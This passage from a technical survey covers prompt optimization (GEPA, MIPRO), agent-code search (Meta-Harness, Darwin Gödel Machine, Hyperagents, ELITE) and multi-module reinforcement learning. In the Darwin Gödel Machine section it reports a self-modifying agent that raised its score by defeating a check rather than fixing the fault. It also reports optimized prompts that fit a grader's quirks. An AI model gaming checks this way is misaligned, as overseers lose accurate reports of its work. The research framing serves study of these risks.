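4. The optimizer runs the changed program on the same three tasks. If the average score doesn't rise, it discards the change.
5. If the score does rise, the changed program joins the pool, and the optimizer scores it on every task in a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

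Step 4 tests a change on only three tasks, so a useless one can pass by luck. This does limited harm, because GEPA returns a candidate only if it has the best average on the validation set, which has 300 tasks for some benchmarks. A good change that happens to fail on its three tasks is harder to recover, because the optimizer discards it and the rewriting model would have to generate it again.

### Keeping specialists

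An optimizer that always builds on the candidate with the best average score tends to get stuck refining one strategy. GEPA instead uses a Pareto rule, which keeps candidates that score best on particular validation tasks.

Suppose there are three validation tasks. Candidate P solves tasks 1 and 2, Q solves only task 3, and R solves only task 1. GEPA drops R because P does at least as well on every task and better on one. P is best on two tasks and Q on one, so GEPA builds on P with probability 2/3 and on Q with probability 1/3. An optimizer that always built on the candidate with the highest average score would never choose Q.

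Agrawal and colleagues tested the Pareto rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score rose by 12.44 points with this rule, by 6.05 when the optimizer always built on the best candidate, and by 5.11 when it kept the best four.

The rule keeps both P and Q in the search, even though they may encode quite different priorities. Those priorities are reconciled only if a later rewrite finds prompts that handle all three tasks, or if GEPA's optional merge step combines P and Q.

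A merge needs two candidates that share an ancestor, each perform at least as well as that ancestor on average, and have improved different modules. If one has a better planner prompt and the other a better checker prompt, the merged program takes both. Each prompt was written without accounting for the other, so the merge only works if the two improvements are compatible.

Merging raised GEPA's average gain from 12.19 to 13.33 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, but lowered it from 9.62 to 7.17 with Qwen3 8B. The worst result was on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact rules about its output. The merged version scored 28.23, compared with 36.90 for the original prompts. GEPA returns the candidate that did best in validation, so this loss appeared only on the test set, which uses kinds of rules that the optimizer had never seen. Agrawal and colleagues think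 they merged at the wrong times for Qwen3 8B.

### Gains over reinforcement learning, and how they depend on the task

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt each task several times and shifts its weights toward the attempts that scored better than the rest. GRPO always had 24,000 runs. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B on held-out tests.

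| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Runs GEPA used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (exact rules about output) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
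| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.62 points on average, compared with 3.68 for GRPO, while using about a sixth as many runs. Most of GEPA's runs were for validation. It reached its best results after giving the rewriting model records from only 79 to 737 training runs.

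GRPO won on AIME-2025 by six points, which is about two problems, because the test has only 30, each attempted five times. Both mathematics benchmarks use a single-module program, so only the other four benchmarks test how well GEPA optimizes several prompts at once. GEPA's largest leads over GRPO were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where several modules have to work together to find the right articles.

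The comparison depends partly on how Agrawal and colleagues set up the reinforcement learning. For the programs with several modules, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They also trained all the model's weights on a simpler version of HoVer and found a similar gap.

Later work suggests that no prompt optimizer is best for every task. Vassilyev and colleagues studied single agents that read a playbook, a list of task rules that a stronger model edits after seeing the agent fail. For an agent running GPT-5.4 Nano, GEPA raised accuracy on web research (BrowseComp+) from 40.7% to 48.7%. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate several apps for everyday tasks, GEPA lowered the same model's score from 81.5% to 76.2%, and from 75.8% to 66.7% on a harder set.

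ACE, a rival method that makes small edits to individual rules, had the opposite effect from GEPA on some tasks. It raised both AppWorld scores, to 86.9% and 80.7%, but lowered the model's accuracy at judging other models' answers from 67.2% to 62.7%. GEPA raised that accuracy to 76.5%. Vassilyev and colleagues ran GEPA on its lightest budget setting, so a longer search might have done better on AppWorld.

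They also tracked 57 AppWorld tasks while the playbook changed. With every version of their optimizer, the agent solved each task at some point, but it never solved more than 93% of them at once. With the steadiest version, an average of 12.3% of the 57 tasks were ones the agent had solved within the last five rounds but now failed. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because an agent's runs vary. But edits can also overwrite each other, and the basic loop adopts an edit without testing whether it raises the score, so the optimizer can undo its own earlier gains.

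### Which module to blame

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues discuss three ways to handle credit assignment when only the whole program has a score.

The greedy method changes one module at a time, rescores the whole program and credits the difference to that change. This makes it hard to credit the wrong module, but some changes only help after another module has improved. In early tests the method worked no better than the alternatives and took much longer.

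MIPRO uses a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score of a combination of prompts from the combinations tried so far. Each trial runs the program on a small batch of tasks and updates the predictions. The search then concentrates on promising combinations. The surrogate can capture cases where two choices work well only together. But it can only choose among existing instructions, so its predictions don't help produce better ones.

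The last way is to show a language model the earlier instructions with their scores and let it infer what helped. One version assigns the whole program's score to each module's instruction, which treats them all as equally responsible for the result.

GEPA cycles through the modules, so it hardly chooses which one to blame. The rewriting model has to infer from the record what the current module contributed to the result, and GEPA then checks the change by rerunning the whole program on three tasks. Sometimes the rewriting model also gets feedback on individual stages. On HotpotQA, for example, the grader's comments list the relevant articles the program still hadn't found at each stage. GEPA therefore decides whether to keep a change based on the whole program's performance, even when the feedback used to write it was about a single stage.

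*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares nine strategies for choosing what information to show the model that rewrites the prompt, while keeping a search similar to GEPA's. Qwen3.5-9B both did the tasks and rewrote the prompt. No strategy was best on all five datasets. Showing the rewriting model only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but most of that came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The same strategy lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

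When the rewriting model saw only the task description and the current prompt, the average gain was 1.4 points without screening and 4.5 points when its proposals were first screened on a few examples. Surprisingly, the screened gain was slightly more than the 3.6 points from showing the model an ordinary mix of successes and failures. On these tasks, much of the benefit seems to come from proposing plausible changes and discarding the bad ones, rather than from correctly diagnosing what went wrong, which fits selection pressure better than careful repair. But Zhou and Cheng ran each optimization only once, and each program had a single prompt, so the rewriting model never had to choose between modules.

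### Two modules that have to match

Even a perfectly accurate end-to-end score can leave a worse combination of prompts in place. Suppose the first module in a program takes notes and the second uses them to write an answer. The notes can be prose (A) or a table (B), and the second module's prompt can be written for prose (A) or for a table (B). The program's scores are:

| | Second module expects A | Second module expects B |
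| --- | --- | --- |
| First module writes A | 1 | 0 |
| First module writes B | 0 | 2 |

The program starts at (A, A), with a score of 1. Changing only the first module gives (B, A), and changing only the second gives (A, B), both of which score 0. An optimizer that changes one module at a time and keeps only improvements rejects both changes, so it never reaches (B, B).

GEPA's ordinary step works this way. A merge could build (B, B) from (B, A) and (A, B), but neither of those ever enters the pool. Another route would be to change the second module to accept both formats, then switch the first module to tables. But the first change leaves the score at 1, and GEPA only accepts changes that raise it.

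The Pareto rule can help GEPA reach (B, B) if (B, A) does better than (A, A) on a few unusual tasks. (B, A) may then pass its trial on three of those tasks and stay in the pool as a specialist, and GEPA can change its second module to reach (B, B). This cannot happen if mismatches score 0 on every task, as in the table.

MIPRO can try (B, B) directly if it has proposed both B prompts. Two options for each of two modules give only four combinations, but real programs have far more. In the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, a newer version of MIPRO proposed 18 instructions for each module. The HotpotQA program has four modules, so there are 18⁴ = 104,976 combinations of instructions, and the optimizer used at most 7,000 runs on any benchmark.

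Keeping a separate average for each module's choices is riskier. Suppose the second module uses B in a share q of the trials. In the first module, B then earns an average of 2q and A earns 1 − q. B looks better only if

2q > 1 − q, or q > 1/3.

If a search starts at (A, A) and rarely tries B, each module's record will make B look worse than A, even though (B, B) is the best combination.

The modules in (A, A) agree on a format, and someone who inspected the two prompts would find nothing wrong. An optimizer of this kind can therefore make modules fit together well and still miss a better arrangement that requires changing two of them at once.

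### What the optimized prompts contain

The coherence argument would predict that modules come to share general priorities, in addition to fitting together well. Agrawal and colleagues and Zhou and Cheng both print many of the prompts their optimizers produced, so readers can look for shared priorities directly.

Most of the added text consists of narrow rules. By default, GEPA asks the rewriting model for niche facts about the task, as well as any strategy that generalizes. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompt for the final answer grew from one line into a long guide, with rules such as giving a nickname without a full sentence, answering yes-or-no questions with a single word, and distinguishing "English" from "British". It also includes the answers to a few sample questions, such as a racing driver's nickname. With Qwen3 8B, the first summarizer's prompt contains advice about the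 birth dates of American football players and which airports have control towers.

Some prompts do coordinate the modules. The original prompt for the first HotpotQA summarizer asked only for a summary. The optimized prompt describes the module as the first stage of a larger system, asks for names and dates that will help the next search, and tells it not to try to answer the question. The prompt for the next search asks for articles that the first search missed. Both modules now contribute to the final answer in ways the original prompts did not specify, which is evidence that optimizing for an end-to-end score can produce a division of labour. However, the second summarizer kept its original one-line prompt.

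The two IFBench modules with GPT-4.1 Mini come closest to sharing a priority. Both optimized prompts put exact compliance with the user's instructions above everything else. But the second module's original prompt already asked for compliance, and the benchmark measures compliance. On PUPA, the optimized prompt for rewriting a user's request balances getting a useful answer against protecting private data. Those are the two parts of the PUPA score, and the grader's comments list them separately.

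Optimized prompts can also contain contradictions. With Qwen3 8B, the first IFBench module's prompt recommends a "generalizable strategy", while the second module's prompt advises against such strategies unless the user asks for one. Both phrases closely resemble the wording of GEPA's request to the rewriting model and may have been copied from it. The two prompts also tell the program to repeat every query word for word before answering it, apparently because some training queries asked for that. With the same model, the HotpotQA prompt for final answers tells the module to fill gaps with its own knowledge and, two points later, to add no outside knowledge. These prompts came from the versions with the best validation scores, so the contradictions can't have lowered the scores enough for the optimizer to remove them.

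Other rules in the optimized prompts fit the grader. Some LiveBench-Math questions ask for the letter of the correct option written five times, but the grader in Zhou and Cheng's study marked "EEEEE" wrong and required "E". The prompt optimized on failures tells the model to ignore the request and put a single letter in the final-answer box. The prompt optimized on a balance of successes and failures also recommends a single letter, and discusses how the automatic grader probably reads the box. These two prompts had the highest scores on that benchmark, 67.7% and 62.2%, and no other strategy passed 50%. Zhou and Cheng suggest that learning from failures may have improved the model's reasoning, but judging from the prompts, a good part of the gain seems to have come from learning the answer format.

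There is little sign of persistence or of aims beyond the task. One LiveBench-Math prompt tells the model to skip long derivations on hard problems and state a result before it runs out of room. Persistence is also of little use in the programs, because most of their modules run once in a fixed order. It is more useful for an agent in an open-ended loop, but Vassilyev and colleagues report that the playbooks they optimized for AppWorld mainly accumulated specific procedural rules.

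The rules are at least mostly about the task, not tricks that work on one model. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3 8B. The larger model's average score rose by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts optimized on it directly.

Reading a prompt is still an unreliable way to predict what a system will do with it. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, dolphins and the Nile to the ordinary instructions. The model's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it began ending its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

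## Automated search over agent code

Code search can rewrite the text that each module reads, as prompt optimizers do, but it can also add modules, remove them and change when they run. A language model writes a new agent as a program, and the optimizer runs the program on some tasks, scores it, and adds it to an archive with its score. The language model looks through the archive before it writes the next agent. These searches usually don't change the weights of the model inside the agent.

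Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced Meta Agent Search, one of the first methods to work this way. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposing model reads the archive, which can start with a few hand-designed agents, and describes an idea for a new one.
2. It writes the agent as a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer, then reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
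3. The optimizer runs the agent on validation tasks. If the program crashes, the proposing model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
4. The agent joins the archive with its score, however low.

GEPA has no equivalent of step 4, because it would discard a change that failed to raise the score. Hu and colleagues ran their search on small puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid pattern into another. The best agent after 25 rounds had an elaborate way of criticizing and refining its answers. It combined ideas from the agents of rounds 5, 11 and 12, which had not scored especially well.

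The agents found by the search beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading comprehension benchmark and 14.4 points on a mathematics benchmark. Hu and colleagues mention that a search could also score agents on cost, speed or safety, but they scored only task performance.

### What Meta-Harness reads and edits

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposing model much more to read. Like GEPA, it maximizes the average score of whole runs with a frozen model. The proposer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has a folder for each earlier candidate containing its code, scores and full run records, including prompts and tool calls. In the most demanding experiment, Claude Code opened a median of 82 files before each proposal, mostly old code and run records in about equal numbers.

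The run records help with credit assignment because they can show which decision, many steps earlier, led to a failure. Lee and colleagues tested this on text classification. The best scaffold reached 41.3% accuracy on the tasks used for the search when the proposer had only code and scores, 38.7% when it also had summaries of the runs, and 56.7% when it had the full records. GEPA reached 40.2% on the same tasks.

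The proposer can edit a single Python file that holds the prompts, the rules for memory and retrieval, and the control code. It can make a small change to any earlier candidate or rewrite the whole file. It can't change the model's weights, and a separate program scores the candidates. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours.

The table compares the scaffolds that Meta-Harness found with the best rival scaffold on each task. All scores are percentages.

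| Task | Best rival | Meta-Harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classification, three datasets | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Text classification, nine datasets not used in the search | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| Olympiad mathematics with retrieved examples, average of five models | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

Most of the gain on the first three datasets comes from predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry dataset, the new scaffold did slightly worse than the main alternative.

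TerminalBench-2 consists of 89 long command-line tasks. Lee and colleagues started their search from two hand-built scaffolds, the better of which, Terminus-KIRA, scores 74.7 with Opus 4.6. The search raised this score by 1.7 points to 76.4, a gain of one to two tasks. A rival score of 81.8 is higher, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the public code. They used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They checked the new code for text copied from particular tasks, but this kind of check can miss subtler overfitting.

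They motivate their work with a much larger gap, a sixfold difference in performance between scaffolds around the same model, taken from a benchmark of mobile-app development. That gap suggests that a bad scaffold can waste most of what a model can do, but it is a poor guide to how much a search can improve a good scaffold. In these experiments, the improvement was a few points.

### A wasteful loop that survived the search

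The log of the TerminalBench-2 search includes a conflict much like that of the coding agent that cycles among three versions of a function. Terminus-KIRA makes the agent declare a task done, gives it a checklist, and then makes it confirm by declaring the task done again. If the agent runs a command after the checklist to check its work, the scaffold cancels the first declaration and the agent gets the checklist again. The proposer found runs in which the agent had solved the task early and then spent 15 to 40 or more extra steps in this loop.

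The proposer tried removing the confirmation step, and that version scored 57.8%, compared with 64.4% for the starting scaffold. It also had a new prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself, and the proposer concluded that agents were deleting things they still needed. But a later version that removed the cancelling rule also scored below the starting scaffold.

After six failures in a row, the proposer left the control code unchanged and only added one command at the start of each run. The command lists the available files, programming languages and package managers, so the model doesn't spend its first few steps finding this out. This was the best candidate so far, but it still contains the wasteful loop.

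The lower scores may partly be noise, because a single run over 89 tasks at a pass rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. The extra checking may also have caught enough mistakes to be worth the steps, which the pass rate doesn't count. Either way, an optimizer that could edit all of the code found two conflicting rules, tried to fix the conflict, and kept both.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

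In Meta-Harness, the proposer stays the same throughout the search. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each agent writes its own successors. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

The search starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the optimizer picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own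 parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The search used those same tasks to choose parent agents, so some of the gain may be specific to them. A separate search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%, and most of those tasks were not used in the search.

The improvements also carried over between benchmarks and to a newer model, although unevenly. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot search scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

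In one reported case, a descendant raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to detect. An archive makes this problem worse because high-scoring agents have more children, which inherit their code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they produced.

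The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding skill being useful for self-modification, but an agent that gets better at reviewing research papers doesn't get better at rewriting itself as a result. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) addresses this problem by combining a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself in one editable program. In the main experiments, only the rules for scoring agents and choosing parents stay fixed.

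On held-out tests, this system's accuracy at predicting whether a conference accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71%, and its score at designing rewards for training a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The original agent scored 0% only because its answers were in the wrong format, so the first gain overstates the progress. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these two tasks by hand scored 59% and 0.348, and neither score differed from this system's by a statistically significant amount.

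Zhang and colleagues took some meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent that grades olympiad mathematics. The median score was 0.620, compared with 0.0 for the original meta agent. Here too the starting agent failed because of its output format, so part of the meta agents' skill may be noticing and fixing that kind of problem. When the meta agents could keep changing over 200 rounds, runs that started with evolved ones scored 0.640 and runs that started from scratch scored 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

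Zhang and colleagues attribute the skill to habits such as tracking scores and keeping notes. According to the notes from one search, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, generation 64 was better balanced, and a later version should combine the two. When a change then made the agent accept 94% of papers, the meta agent wrote stricter criteria for rejection and set itself a target of 62–64% accuracy.

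This is goal pursuit across many model calls. The meta agent states an aim in terms of the score, measures how far off it is and adjusts. Selection probably contributed, since the original meta agent did much worse. A meta agent never gets a score of its own, so its code spreads only if the agents it writes do well, possibly several generations later. But the experimenters also told it to improve the agent, showed it the past results and told it how many rounds were left, so a capable model might start keeping such notes with very little selection.

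### Improvement without a benchmark score

Self-improving programs have long needed outside evaluation. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to weed out the bad ones, according to Ren and colleagues' survey of self-improving agents. Benchmarks now automate this, but they are slow and expensive to run.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe ELITE, a search method in which no version of the agent attempts a benchmark task until the search is over. In each generation, a model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of itself. It then reads the results, decides which changes work well together, and writes them into a single new version. Fixed checks reject versions that don't run, modify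 forbidden files or break the basic rules for calling tools.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related method that judges agents by how well their descendants do. Both Gödel machines used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. The scores below are percentages for agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and those for the three methods are averages over three searches.

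| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (the same 60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

ELITE gained almost as much on the 60 tasks as the methods that had trained on them, so most of that improvement didn't require selection on task scores. The other two methods gained almost nothing on the two benchmarks they hadn't used, which would be expected if selection mostly fits an agent to the tasks it is scored on. Gains did carry over in the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, but those began with much weaker agents that had more obvious faults to fix.

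For a closer comparison, Ren and colleagues kept ELITE's seven separate copies but, instead of combining them, selected the copy that solved the most tasks in a set of 30 from SWE-bench Pro. The selected copy scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly below the original agent. They ran this comparison only once.

The checks partly replace selection. Without them, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the original agent's 62.7%. But they only remove broken agents. The choice among working changes depends on the model's judgement, from its training, about what makes a good coding agent, and on the researchers' instructions. The researchers tell the model to produce "one coherent integrated child" and to leave out redundant or conflicting parts.

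Any coherence in the resulting code therefore comes from asking a model to produce it. Coherence arguments give no reason to expect it, because the search never rejects a version for losing something of value. The model also checks mostly for technical conflicts, such as two changes that make incompatible assumptions about how the program runs, so two modules with different priorities could pass as compatible.

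### Which features carry an aim

These searches make many small repairs, such as letting the agent edit one line of a file instead of replacing the whole file, or telling it when a command has failed. They also repeatedly find a few larger features, which differ in how much they keep the agent working toward one goal.

Retries produce coherence when a single rule judges all the attempts. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent tries a task several times and, among the attempts whose test run succeeds, keeps the one that passes the most tests. If two are tied, it prefers the one with fewer error messages. An agent with this rule can't cycle among three versions of a function, because each replacement has to rank above the version it replaces. This is coherence in the strict sense, although it covers only the attempts at one task and takes only a few lines of control code. Some of the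 benefit of retries may come from trying more often.

Verification mostly fixes local problems. In one run of an ELITE agent, an added review step removed three leftover database files, containing 15,710 lines of text, from a finished patch. Another ELITE agent checks the syntax of each Python file right after writing it. One of the text classifiers that Meta-Harness found uses a more elaborate check. It asks the model to guess a label, retrieves five similar examples with that label and five with other labels, and then asks the model whether to change its guess. The two calls share the goal of labeling one input, but no goal beyond that.

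The task agents' memory mostly stores facts. The Meta-Harness classifiers save labelled examples, and the hyperagents that design robot rewards keep a list of the simulator's variables. These facts help the next call pursue its goal but don't determine what that goal is. The meta agents' notes are different because they include a target and a plan for reaching it.

Those notes are also the clearest case of planning, which is hard to find in the task agents even though it should be the most direct way to keep many calls on one aim. In one ELITE generation, the model rejected an extra planning stage and kept a program that finds the test files without calling a model. Current models may already plan well enough within a call that a separate planner adds little.

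A search policy, meaning a rule for where to look next, can be local or long-lasting. The Meta-Harness scaffold for mathematics uses keywords to sort problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and each group has its own rule for retrieving solved examples. The proposer built this scaffold by merging a candidate that was good at geometry with one that was good at combinatorics. Each problem follows only one rule, so the rules don't have to be consistent with each other. By contrast, one meta agent wrote a program that compares the average score of recent generations with that of earlier ones and uses the trend to decide what to build on. The program applies this policy throughout the search, with the aim of raising the score.

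### How much pressure code search applies

Code search meets the reach condition better than it meets the other three conditions for coherence pressure. It can change every prompt, tool and memory rule, and the code that connects them. An optimizer that edits one prompt at a time can get stuck when two modules have to switch to a new format together. Code search avoids this problem because it can change both modules in one edit.

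The scores cover whole runs but usually leave out what a conflict wastes. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents score only how well an agent does its tasks, so extra model calls lower the score only if the agent runs out of time or makes more mistakes. For text classification, Meta-Harness also measures how much text the scaffold adds to the model's context. It keeps every scaffold that no other beats on both accuracy and length. The final list had eight, from one with 40.1% accuracy and about 5,400 added characters to one with 48.6% and about 45,500. This removes scaffolds that add text without improving accuracy, but whoever picks one from the list still has to decide how much added text a gain in accuracy is worth.

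The tasks are a bigger limitation. Most are separate jobs with a single test of success, such as fixing one bug, labelling one text or judging one paper. Selection on these tasks can favour an agent that sticks to one aim until the bug is fixed, but it does not reward keeping the same priorities from one bug to the next. Hyperagents comes slightly closer to rewarding this, because an agent that fails an early trial on either papers or robots gets zero for all the remaining tasks in both. One program therefore has to do both jobs, though it can use entirely separate code for each.

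Small conflicts are also easy to miss because the scores come from few tasks. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agents were tested on at most 60. A proposer that reads the run records can spot the waste, as Claude Code did with the confirmation loop, but whether its fix is chosen still depends on a noisy score. ELITE can adopt such a fix because the code looks better, but it can adopt a harmful change for the same reason. In the search that Ren and colleagues analysed most closely, two of the five accepted versions solved fewer tasks than the version before.

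## Reinforcement learning across several model calls

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which prompt optimizers and code search usually leave unchanged. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the text from good attempts more likely and the text from bad attempts less likely. A developer can do this with the whole scaffold running, as some AI companies do inside their own products. The score then affects every module that uses the trained weights, including modules whose prompts nobody has edited.

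### The same push for every call

GRPO, the method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, scores several runs on the same task and compares them with each other. If the runs score r₁ to r_G, the advantage of run i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose four runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are

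+1, +1, −1, −1.

If only one of four runs succeeds, that run gets +1.73 and each failed run gets −0.58. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in a run with a positive advantage, and lowers it in a run with a negative one. Every call in a run gets the same advantage. Suppose the four runs are attempts to write a function that returns the length of February. In the first, the planner omits the century rule, but the checker catches the mistake. In the third, the plan is right, but the coder adds a bug that the checker misses. Training then makes the faulty plan more likely, because its run got +1, and the correct plan less likely, because its run got −1.

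These errors average out over many runs. Suppose half of all plans include the century rule, and that runs pass 70% of the time with it and 30% without it. In a large group the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a plan with the rule gets an average advantage of

(0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +0.4,

and a plan without it gets −0.4. A choice that makes no difference to the result, such as the name of a variable, averages zero. But each single run gives +1 or −1, so even after 25 runs the average for a choice has a standard error of about 0.2.

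The averages also depend on what the other modules currently do. If the checker catches every century error, leaving out the rule doesn't lower the reward, so training gives the planner no incentive to include it. Training therefore fits each module to the current behavior of the other modules, which doesn't necessarily make it good at its task in general.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, finds that nearly all methods assign credit from the full outcome in this way. Assigning credit gets harder as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, cites a setup in which coding agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run. If a run fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. In one set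 of experiments that Zhang describes, agents trained on full outcomes began repeating the same actions because the training signal didn't distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

### Grouping calls by module

Standard GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. In a program with several modules, each module has a different prompt, and even one module's input changes from run to run because it depends on earlier calls. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) introduces mmGRPO, an adaptation of GRPO for such programs.

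The main version groups calls by module and by order. In the coding agent, the coder's first calls from all the runs on a task would form one group, and its second calls another. Each call gets the final score of its run rather than a separate grade for its module, and the advantage formula applies within each group. If the checker accepts the first attempt, the run has no second coder call, so mmGRPO can fill a short group by repeating calls already in it.

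Ziems and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on three programs. The first uses a single module to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types. The second uses one module to remove private details from a request before an outside model sees it, and another to write the final answer. The third searches for the articles needed to check a claim, using a query-writing module and a note-taking module over four rounds. The modules in each program shared one set of added weights. Training took 750 steps, each with 4 tasks and 12 runs per task, for a total of 36,000 runs. The scores below are averages over three repetitions. MIPROv2 is a newer version of the prompt optimizer MIPRO.

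| Program and model | Before | MIPROv2 | mmGRPO | MIPROv2, then mmGRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank questions, Llama | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Bank questions, Qwen3 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| Private requests, Llama | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| Private requests, Qwen3 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Claim checking, Llama | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| Claim checking, Qwen3 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
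| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Training the weights was only slightly better on average than optimizing the prompts, and it took 18.7 hours on two GPUs instead of 1.4 hours on one. Doing both worked best. On claim checking, mmGRPO improved Llama's score by 0.7 points when it started from the original prompts and by 4.9 when it started from the optimized ones. Ziems and colleagues think a weak starting program produces too few good runs to learn from.

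With Qwen3 on claim checking, grouping whole runs scored 75.3, compared with 71.0 for grouping single calls. The whole-run version also used a different loss function and tuned batch sizes, so the grouping may not be the reason for the higher score.

Some of the learned behaviour involves two modules. In one example, the claim was that Manning Field was named after a certain football player. Before training, the note-taker copied this into its list of facts, although no search result had confirmed it. After training with mmGRPO, and with the same prompt, it wrote that the results did not mention any such naming, so the query writer can see what is still missing. Ziems and colleagues picked their examples from claims on which the trained program did better, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

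### Coordinated reflexes

The query writer also switched from sending the search engine whole questions to sending strings of names and keywords, which suit that engine better.

Neither change requires a module to represent the goal of finding all the right articles. Keyword queries and notes about missing evidence both appeared more often in runs that scored well, so both got more positive updates. The two habits fit together because training strengthened each one in runs that contained the other, much as selection did with the replicators' reflexes in *Agency and Coherence*.

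Switching to a search engine that works better with full questions would help distinguish a reflex from a goal, because a module acting on reflex would keep producing keywords. The module's language model may be able to adapt, since it learned a great deal before this training, but a higher score on the original search engine is not evidence that it would.

### A separate signal for each part

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, avoid the uniform push by learning a local reward for each component. To train the coder's local reward, for example, their method would run the system up to the coder, sample two different outputs, and finish the run several times from each. The output with the better average final score is y⁺ and the other is y⁻. The local reward r then learns from many such pairs by minimizing

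−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where x is the coder's input and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when r rates the better output well above the worse one.

Optimas then picks a component at random and improves it against its local reward. The component can be a prompt, a set of weights, a choice of model or a numerical setting. Optimas keeps the change only if the overall score rises on a small validation set. It keeps updating the local rewards, because a change to the coder can alter which plans are useful.

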